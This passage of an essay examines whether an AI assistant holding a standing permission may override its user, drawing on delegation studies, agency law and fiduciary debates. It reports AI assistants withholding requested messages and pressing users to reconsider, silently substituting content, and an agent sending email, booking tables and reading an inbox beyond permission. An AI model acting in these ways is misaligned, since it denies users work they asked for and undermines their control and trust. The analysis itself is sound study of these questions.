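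In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot found that people gave up money to keep control, both when they stood to gain and when they stood to lose. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the researchers had asked participants how well they expected to do and accounted for their answers. Participants seemed to know that keeping control was costing them money.

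These results add a term to the cost test. If *V* is what Dana would pay to keep a decision for herself, then

total cost of delegating = *D* + (*p* × *L*) + *V*

In the insurance example, delegating saved her $215, so she should still delegate unless deciding for herself is worth more than that to her. But once she had chosen a plan, letting the assistant overrule her saved only about $10, so she could care only a little about deciding for herself and still want her own plan.

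The experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't show how large *V* is for health insurance. *V* could be negative for somebody who dreads the subject, because she would pay to be rid of the decision. People like to decide some things and not others, and *V* is probably negative for Sunstein's busy or anxious delegators, so his argument and his experiment are compatible.

### Patients who leave it to the doctor

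Degner and Sloan (1992), in *Decision Making During Serious Illness*, asked 436 people recently diagnosed with cancer how they wanted to choose a treatment, and 59% wanted their doctors to choose. Of 482 members of the public, 64% thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that healthy people underestimate how much they would delegate when ill. Surveys that ask people to imagine using an AI agent could also underestimate how much they would delegate, or could overestimate it.

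Levinson, Kao and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,765 American adults for *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*. They found that 52% preferred to leave the final decision to their doctor, while 96% wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion. At least 48% must therefore have wanted the doctor to consult them first and then decide. This doesn't show that they would let a doctor operate after they had said no.

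### What people would hand to an AI agent

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They wrote five scenarios for each of nine areas of life, and each participant answered the question for one scenario from every area.

| Area of life | AI does none of it | AI does all of it | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) |
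|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.06 |

In most answers (69%), people chose to delegate some of the task but not all of it. They chose to delegate the whole task most often in communication (25.3% of answers). A setting like Dana's, which treats flights and feelings the same way, doesn't match how people answered.

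Trust was the factor most strongly associated with delegation. An extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with about half a point more delegation, after the researchers accounted for the kind of task and people's backgrounds. People also delegated more if they had already used AI for the same task, and less if they worried that handing it over would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy had no clear association with delegation once the analysis included these other factors. These are correlations, so they don't show that making an AI more trustworthy would lead people to delegate more.

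Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some help how the AI should give it, and describe the typical answer as "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of the important decisions. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to ask before confirming one. But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. The other participants seem more likely to have assumed they would have the last word than to have been willing to give it up, because nothing in the question suggested that the AI might refuse.

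The participants were also unusually familiar with language models, since 54% used them at least daily. People with less experience might delegate less, and even the participants who used AI were only imagining these particular agents.

### Sharing someone's values and acting for them

A defender of Dana's assistant might say that people hold back because they doubt that an AI shares their values, and that they would let it act if it understood them well enough. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people in the United States and Britain.

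Each participant filled in a questionnaire about values, which the researchers used to set up three AI advisers for that person. Suppose a participant cares more about friends than about achievement, and a friend's birthday party clashes with preparing a presentation for work. The advisers would respond as follows:

- One recommends the party, because being there shows that you care. It shares the participant's values and reaches the decision that those values seem to favour.
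- Another recommends the party because it will strengthen your reputation. It reaches the favoured decision for reasons the participant finds less important.
- The last recommends staying at home, because a friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself. It shares the participant's values but recommends the opposite decision.

Participants read advice on eight such dilemmas and picked the adviser they would want to ask. The adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision got 40% of the choices. The adviser that matched both got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%.

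That result is weaker support than it seems for an assistant that raises objections based on what Dana cares about, because the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do. Some people who value friendship highly would still have stayed at home to work, so the adviser that supposedly disagreed with them was agreeing. Similarly, an assistant that estimates Dana's deeper interests may correctly identify what she values and still be wrong about what she would choose.

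The researchers then described new tasks, such as dealing with a conflict with someone close or screening job applicants, and let participants refuse all three advisers. Participants refused all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them on the same tasks. They refused 27% of the time when the adviser would draft a message they could edit, though the situations were different. By the researchers' count, 28 of the 121 participants would not let any adviser act on any task.

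So more than a third of the time, people would not let an AI act for them, even though they could pick one built around their own values. Park and colleagues conclude that alignment with someone's values is not the same as permission to act. Participants couldn't see what the advisers would do in the new tasks, and some might have been more willing if they could, but Dana was in the same position when she switched on her setting.

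### When an agent disagrees

Few studies come close to testing whether people would let an AI overrule them. One concerns advance care planning, in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) had 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore train an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them.

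Participants told the agent what mattered to them, including how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they first decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons and judged whether it matched what they would want. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

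Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%). In 9 of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant accepted its recommendation. Together with the 10 cases in which the participant did not agree, this means the two had started with different answers in 19 cases, and the participant adopted the agent's answer in nearly half of them.

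This may support the idea of deeper interests, if the agent found the answer that these people would give after more thought. One participant said that it had put her feelings into words. But people may also have deferred to a fluent explanation of a subject they found difficult, and the researchers didn't check later whether they still agreed. Another participant complained that the agent was too agreeable and should have challenged him more.

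On either reading, the agent persuaded people and didn't overrule them. If it had acted on its own recommendation in the 19 cases of disagreement, participants would still have thought it wrong in 10 of them after hearing its reasons. So people can agree with an agent 87% of the time and still judge it wrong in more than half of the cases where it would override them. The sample is tiny, but Dana's assistant had the same problem in the invented example of 1,000 matters.

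Agreeing with the agent also didn't mean people wanted it to decide. One man agreed with it in four of the five scenarios but still thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a bot. Several others wanted a doctor or relative to sign off on its decisions.

Some participants wanted an agent that would follow their wishes even when other people objected. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor something else. An agent that followed her wishes would have overruled him, and she might well have wanted it to. But a person who wants protection from panicking relatives hasn't agreed to let an agent overrule her own refusal while she can still decide.

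The Bipolar UK survey remains the clearest evidence that people will accept being overruled, but it was about psychiatric crises. None of the studies of AI agents described here asked competent adults whether an assistant should refuse an order they had just given and still wanted carried out. Yang's experiment recorded what people did when an assistant resisted them, not whether they would have agreed to the resistance beforehand.

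### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of how delegation turns out in real life, which surveys can't show. They studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from the models' ratings and summaries.

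One of the things they looked for was "action distortion", which happens when a conversation with an AI leads someone to act in a way that doesn't fit that person's own values. An example is a woman who cares about a forest, asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it, and submits a text that doesn't reflect her view. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning how far the user had handed over decisions or actions that depend on personal values:

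- In mild cases, which made up about 1 in 47 conversations, the user asked for direction on something minor, such as whether to send a message now.
- In moderate cases, about 1 in 113, the user delegated some significant but separate decisions.
- In severe cases, about 1 in 6,000, the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

Most commonly, Claude wrote a complete script. Some users, for instance, repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and got exact wording, emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying. They often sent the messages with little or no change. People in these conversations asked Claude to take over, and Anthropic's summary of the research stresses that Claude was not overriding anyone.

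The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user coming back to express regret. They found signs of action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, which is about 270 of the 1.5 million, or roughly 1 in 50 of those with moderate or severe potential. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me."

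The true figure is probably higher, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own. A user who regretted a message but complained to a friend, or opened a new chat, would not appear in the count. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a rating that is one level off can still be quite wrong. The figures are more useful as evidence that such regret happens than as an estimate of how often.

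### How people rated the same kind of help

To gauge users' opinions, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, but the rate was below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values.

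People may enjoy handing over decisions until they find out what happens, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers used regret as one sign of actual distortion, so the poor ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. They also compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users from approval to regret.

The exception was users who had come to believe something false and had apparently acted on it. They kept rating their conversations above average, and most showed no regret, presumably because they still held the belief.

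### What regret says about the original permission

The people who sent Claude's messages had asked for the words, received them and sent them. Their consent was about as recent and specific as consent can be, yet they regretted sending the messages. A critic of Dana's assistant therefore can't take regret as proof that users never really consented. Consent still counts after the user regrets the result, provided that the assistant did what the user asked.

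Users' regrets about delegating differ in what they show about consent. If Dana says, "I wish I hadn't let it choose my dental plan," she is unhappy with the result. If she says, "I had no idea it could sign me up for one," she is giving evidence about what she thought she was permitting. People can make the second kind of complaint even when they like the result, as happened in the earlier email experiment. A company that records only user satisfaction will miss this difference.

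One surprised user may not have read the description of the setting. But if many users report surprise at the same kind of act, the description may be misleading in a way that the company's tests on new users missed.

Satisfaction is also flawed evidence. Later approval can count for something, as the discussion of subsequent consent showed, but people can't approve of an act they don't know about. Suppose an assistant changes 100 bookings without telling users, who notice 10 of the changes and object to 8. The company receives 8 complaints about 100 bookings, which looks like a 92% success rate, even though users objected to 80% of the changes they noticed.

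People who dislike overrides also tend to leave. Suppose that 1,000 people switch on a setting like Dana's, the assistant overrides each of them once, and 400 switch it off in annoyance. If 540 of the remaining 600 say they are happy, the company can report 90% approval among current users, even though only 54% of the people the assistant overrode are known to have approved.

A fairer test would first ask volunteers, before they switched the setting on, what they expected the assistant to do in particular cases. The assistant would then hold a random selection of their impulsive purchases and let the others through after stating its doubts, telling people each time what it had done. The researchers would ask for reactions that day and again a month later, including from anyone who had left. This would show whether holding a purchase helped people more than a warning did, and whether those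 who were glad of it had known what they were agreeing to. Even if 70% were glad, that would only be a reason to offer Dana the setting with an honest description, since she might be one of the other 30%.

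## Terms on which agents hold a standing permission

An honest description of Dana's setting would have to cover what the assistant may do with her permission, how long it may continue and how she can stop it. People who act for others have long worked under rules on these points. A photographer's business manager may deposit cheques and accept bookings for years without asking about each one, but the photographer stays in charge. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American rules that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

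### Reading instructions and obeying them

Under the Restatement, an agent has authority to do something if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has expressed that the principal wishes it. Dana's assistant therefore needs a reasonable belief about what she wishes at one in the morning, after she has replied "Buy it now," and can't rely on what it reasonably believed on the day she switched on the setting.

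The rules on interpretation make it hard for a defender to answer that Dana's overall wish is for the assistant to act on her deeper interests. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text that reprints the rules, explains that authority covers what the principal expressly asks for and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to it. An agent driving a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to her. So the assistant may fill gaps in "act on what I would really want", and the dental plan might be one such gap. But a reasonable listener would hardly take those words as a request to disregard Dana's next order.

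The legal scholar Noam Kolt, who applies agency law to AI agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), notes that an agent must infer reasonably what the principal wants done, which can mean departing from an explicit instruction, and must sometimes ask. Suppose Dana tells the assistant to book a train for "Friday the 14th" and the 14th is a Saturday. It can't follow her words exactly, so it should check her calendar or ask her. Once she says she meant the Saturday, there is nothing left to interpret, and the assistant should book that train, because an agent has a duty to comply with all lawful instructions.

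An agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If Dana has told the assistant to buy tickets for every concert at a hall near her flat, and her email shows that she has moved to another city, it should stop buying them. An agent's estimate of what the principal would want can fill gaps in the agent's authority or end it, but it cannot override an instruction the principal has just given.

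### Ending the arrangement

A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, "notwithstanding any agreement" to the contrary, and the revocation takes effect as soon as the agent has notice of it. She may owe compensation if the revocation breaks a contract.

The American Law Institute lists two exceptions. One covers certain rights to vote on someone's behalf, such as a shareholder's. The other covers powers that protect somebody else's interest, as when a borrower gives a lender the power to sell her car if she stops paying. She can't cancel that power while she still owes the money. Dana's setting is supposed to exist for her own benefit, so the reason for this exception doesn't apply. Under agency law, Dana could wake at one in the morning and revoke even the rule she wrote about late-night clothes orders. Justifying an assistant that kept to the rule until noon would require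 the separate argument for Ulysses contracts.

An agent also does not gain power when the principal stops thinking clearly. By default, when a principal loses the capacity to do something, the agent loses the authority to do it for her once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. She can change this default with a written document that makes the authority begin when she loses capacity or continue after that. Being tired at one in the morning is neither a permanent loss of capacity nor one that a court has declared.

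An agent can also give up the authority by telling the principal, and this is the best defence of the refused order. An assistant that won't place the order can decline the job, much as a human agent can resign, but it can't keep the job and overrule Dana about how to do it. To decline properly, it has to hand the task back by telling Dana at once, leaving the item in her basket and making sure she can log in to the shop without the assistant.

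### Loyalty, care and candour

Human agents owe their principals loyalty, care and candour as well as obedience. Under the duty of loyalty, an agent may not take payments from third parties in connection with the principal's transactions, act for the other side of a deal, help her competitors, or use her property and confidential information for other purposes. Under the duty of care, the agent must exercise competent and informed judgment. Under the duty of candour, the agent must make a reasonable effort to tell her the facts she would wish to have or that bear on the agent's duties. Kolt points out that candour is hard to apply to AI agents, because finding out what such a system "knows" is an open scientific problem. This difficulty doesn't arise with the silent booking, because the switch would be visible in a log of Dana's request and the booking.

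Clients can waive some of this protection. A principal may consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal if

- the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly with her and discloses the material facts, apart from those she already knows or doesn't wish to know; and
- her consent concerns a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

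Dana could therefore agree to let the company behind her assistant take a commission from dental insurers, as long as it tells her about the commission. But she couldn't waive her claim to loyalty by agreeing that the company may profit from whatever it does for her. Open-ended advance waivers that clients give lawyers for conflicts of interest ordinarily fail for much the same reason.

### Who receives the permission

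These rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation. Dana gave her permission to an assistant, but a model has no money to compensate her and no control over how its next version will behave. The company that runs it has both. California has taken a step towards holding the company answerable. Vogel (2026) reports in *EqualAI CEO* that state law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

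In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the companies accepted the duties of an agent or a fiduciary. Their warnings, disclaimers and liability caps left most of the risk of relying on the product with the user, and paying for a higher tier generally didn't change that.

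Other software companies accept such duties when their customers insist. Firms that sell software to lawyers routinely agree to act as the law firm's agent in a limited role, because a client's communications might otherwise lose their legal protection. Greenwood proposes that makers of AI agents likewise promise specific duties by contract, accompanied by a file in which the user sets spending limits, approved sellers and how independently the agent may act. In a trial of 40 consumer scenarios, an AI judge decided that GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model working under such a contract, behaved as it should in 33. In some of the failures, the model refused requests that the user had authorised. The trial offers little evidence about loyalty, because the test for conflicts of interest applied to only two scenarios.

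*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange 2026) argues that developers can owe users fiduciary duties whatever their terms state. The argument starts from three features of long-term use: the developer controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, users can't check whether that control serves them, and over time they come to rely on the assistant. These features aren't enough by themselves, since employers have a similar hold over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange treats an undertaking to act in the user's interest as decisive. A developer in effect gives one when it designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user and invites her to depend on it. Lange holds that fiduciary law typically recognises such undertakings even where a contract disavows them. Greenwood is more doubtful and expects standard terms to block the usual legal route to fiduciary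 duties. Courts haven't settled the matter.

One of Lange's cases is close to Dana's. A developer changes its assistant to push back on requests more often, because it judges that users will be better off. It expects to lose business, and it announces the change in advance with its reasons. The developer isn't putting profit first, overlooking a pattern of harm to users or hiding anything, but Lange thinks it still breaches a duty of good faith, like a trustee who manages a client's investments competently but chooses them to suit her own ideology. Users can object even if the developer is right about how they should use the assistant, because they didn't sign up for its view on that.

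However, this duty restricts changes to an assistant people already use and leaves developers wide latitude over the original design. If Dana's assistant had refused orders from the day she first used it, and the company had made that clear, she would have no complaint under Lange's duty of good faith. The duty prevents the company from expanding her permission after she gives it, but doesn't settle whether she gave enough permission in the first place.

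Stanford's policy work is mainly about divided loyalty. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that the developers who train the models and the companies that offer the agents should both owe users a duty of loyalty within the scope of the delegated task, especially in areas such as finance and health. Its example is Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026 and which uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives or whether advertising relationships affect the ranking. Genasci Smith and her co-authors doubt that disclosure alone would fix this, because a customer may never see the options the agent passed over. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would forbid agents from benefiting their providers in ways that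 harm the user.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to earlier proposals to make digital platforms in general fiduciaries for their users. As Lange summarises their objections, the conflict of interest is built into the business, nobody could enforce the duty at such a scale, and the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange replies with a narrower proposal that applies only to assistants people use over long periods, and asks developers to separate the teams that pursue engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users. Lange holds that a company must stop the conflicted activity if it can neither remove the conflict nor keep it from affecting its judgment. This concedes a lot to the critics, because Lange also thinks developers have difficulty, with current methods, separating the pursuit of engagement from the way they train assistants.

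Dana has a different reason for caution, which is that a duty to serve her best interests can become an excuse for overruling her. Trustees and agents are both fiduciaries, but a trustee often has to judge for herself what is good for the beneficiary and may refuse his request for money, whereas an agent works under the principal's control. If lawmakers make AI companies fiduciaries, the agent is the better model for an assistant with access to a competent adult's accounts.

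### An assistant that influences the wishes it reads

Even a perfectly loyal company would face a further problem, because its assistant talks to Dana every day and so influences the wishes it later estimates. Critics of choice engines worry about the effects of this over years. Lange describes one way it could happen, in which an assistant optimised for engagement gradually moves a user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, although each reply looks helpful by itself.

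What people want can also change after a single exchange. In Yang's experiment on cancelling an investment, 43% of the people who got the letter they had asked for later said they would rather suspend the investment. Among those who instead got a suspension letter without comment, 70% did. The substitution itself seems to account for about 27 of those 70 percentage points, so a company that surveyed only this group could wrongly credit the assistant with correctly estimating what 70% of them wanted.

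Participants barely noticed the pressure. On a seven-point scale for how much the assistant had questioned their decision, they rated the version that switched the letter 2.57 and the obedient version 2.52. The investment was fictional and the researchers had scripted the assistant's replies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real decisions. But the result is a reason to distrust approval given after an override. A company that wants to test its estimates should record them before the assistant acts, then compare them with what users want after it has followed their instructions.

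### What current assistants do when a user changes course

Yang also tested how six models respond when a user reverses an earlier position. Each model spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether removing an employee called Alex had been right. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to bring Alex back. GPT-5.5 supplied the message in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45. In most of its other runs, Claude withheld the message and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation and complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation was what led models to withhold the message.

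A model could have an opinion without acting on it. When the executive invited comments, the models gave a view based on the earlier discussion in 268 of 270 runs, including those in which they had already written the message. But 71 of the 197 messages they wrote contained changes nobody had requested, many of them apologies or conciliatory phrases. In another scenario, a founder talked through a plan to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing only a pause or delay in the listing.

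Claude's behaviour here fits badly with Anthropic's guidance on bug fixes, which is to object and then try to comply. Developers have since released newer models, and a human assistant might also have queried the reversal, since Yang's executive gave no reason for it. Still, users can't tell from a published principle alone how an assistant will treat their instructions.

Personal agents have exceeded their permissions in simpler ways. Vogel, who heads the AI governance group EqualAI, recounts several complaints about Instinct. Instinct sent an email for an investor without consulting her. It booked a restaurant table for a man who had only asked it to find one, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Another user received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected the account. Vogel concludes that permission to read an inbox shouldn't turn into permission to send email from it.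 OpenAI already sets a similar limit by requiring approval for purchases through Wallet.

### Approving each act or setting bounds

Medicine offers a more systematic way to draw those lines. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale with five levels of autonomy for clinical AI:

- A0, the system provides information.
- A1, it gives advice.
- A2, it prepares an action, such as an order for a test, and a person must authorise that particular action before it goes ahead.
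- A3, it acts within set bounds without asking about each case.
- A4, it manages matters autonomously and adapts as it goes.

Case-by-case authorisation gives way to delegation between A2 and A3, so a standing delegation like Dana's is at A3 or above. Liu and Liu would require a record of what the system may do and under what conditions, and evidence that justifies that much authority in that setting. If the conditions no longer hold, the system should lose some or all of its freedom to act. Liu and Liu offer the scale as a proposal for others to evaluate independently, and they stress that nobody has to aim for the higher levels.

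They apply the levels to each combination of task and action rather than to a whole system. Dana could do the same, putting train tickets at A3, large purchases at A2 and anything to do with her engagement at A0. Her general setting puts everything at A3 or above. The scale also helps to separate acting without asking from overriding an answer, which her setting does not distinguish. It ranks how much a system may do without asking, and no level covers acting against someone who has already answered. An assistant could reach A4 on insurance and still have no authority to refuse a plan that Dana had picked.

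Staying at A2 for everything would bring back the burden that delegation is meant to remove. In one version of Yang's experiment, 61% of people sent a letter when the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, compared with 88% when it simply wrote what they had asked for. Some of those who didn't send one may have been glad to reconsider, but others probably just lost momentum. Yang recommends keeping such pauses for decisions whose stakes justify them.

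### Rewriting Dana's permission

Suppose Dana replaces her one-sentence setting with this:

> Until 31 March, choose insurance, household bills and train tickets for me, up to $600 a time. Every Sunday, send me a list of what you did and how to undo it. If you think something I ask for is a mistake, tell me once, then do it or tell me straight away that you won't. Never substitute something else unless I agree. Stop whenever I tell you to.

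| Term | Defect it cures | Cost in convenience | Effect on the four acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject limits | She can't tell what she has permitted | Matters she didn't foresee come back to her | Allows the dental plan; gives no permission to hold a purchase for a day |
| Expiry date | The permission outlives the facts she based it on | She has to renew it, and it may lapse at a bad moment | None before 31 March; afterwards the assistant must ask before choosing a dental plan |
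| Notice | She can't object to what she doesn't know about | Reading time | Lets her reverse the dental plan; requires the assistant to announce a hold or a refusal |
| Easy withdrawal | An old permission defeats a new request | She loses some protection against her own lapses | Ends the hold when she insists; turns the refusal into declining the job |
| No silent substitution | She carries out a decision she didn't make | Delay when her first choice isn't available | Rules out the silent booking, but the assistant may suggest the alternative |

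A standing permission should limit what the assistant may do, as well as which subjects it may act on. If a user lists insurance, the assistant may choose a policy for her, but that alone doesn't allow it to read her medical messages to do so or turn down a policy she picks herself.

An expiry date has to limit commitments as well as actions. A dental plan that the assistant buys on 30 March could bind Dana for a year, so it should check with her before signing anything that lasts much longer than the permission. The company should also treat the permission as expired if it replaces the model with one that behaves differently. Lange cites research on Replika, an AI companion app, which found that the share of mental-health posts in its user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update changed how the companion behaved. Dana is probably less attached to her assistant, but she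 too would be relying on one that no longer behaves as it did when she agreed.

Notice works only if people can see what has changed. The suspension letter in Yang's experiment appeared in full in the chat, and most people sent it anyway. Yang therefore recommends that an assistant point out, outside the document, any material departure from the request and get explicit approval for it. For Dana, the assistant would write "You asked for the 9:15; this is the 11:40" above the booking and pay nothing until she agrees. A weekly list is enough for actions she can still undo on Sunday, but she needs to hear about any others before they happen.

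Withdrawing permission has to work in practice. It should cut off the agent's access to the account as well as stop new actions, or Dana may end up like the Instinct user who got a summary of her inbox after disconnecting it. Dana must also be able to withdraw permission for a single order, so that she doesn't have to give up help with her bills to get a coat.

She loses the assistant's ability to resist her when she is being foolish. She can recover some of it with a narrow rule of her own, like the one about clothes after 11 p.m. A programmer in Yang's collection of reports, who wanted to learn, told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant followed the programmer's own rule and declined, and the programmer was delighted.

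The ban on silent substitution is the least burdensome term, though it can be a nuisance. If the 9:15 sells out while Dana is in a meeting, the assistant has to wait for her answer and may lose the next train too. She can avoid most of this by approving some substitutes in advance, such as any train within an hour at up to $20 more.

The earlier example of 1,000 matters a year gives a rough idea of the total cost. Dana's general setting was worth $1,600 to her, or $1,900 without the overrides. Suppose 50 of the routine matters fall outside her list under the new terms, which loses her $100. If she values her time at $30 an hour, reading the Sunday list for two minutes a week costs $52 a year, renewing the permission for ten minutes every three months costs $20, and reading 50 objections at half a minute each costs $12.50. Subtracting these losses from $1,900 makes the narrower permission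 worth about $1,715, even if none of the objections changes her mind.
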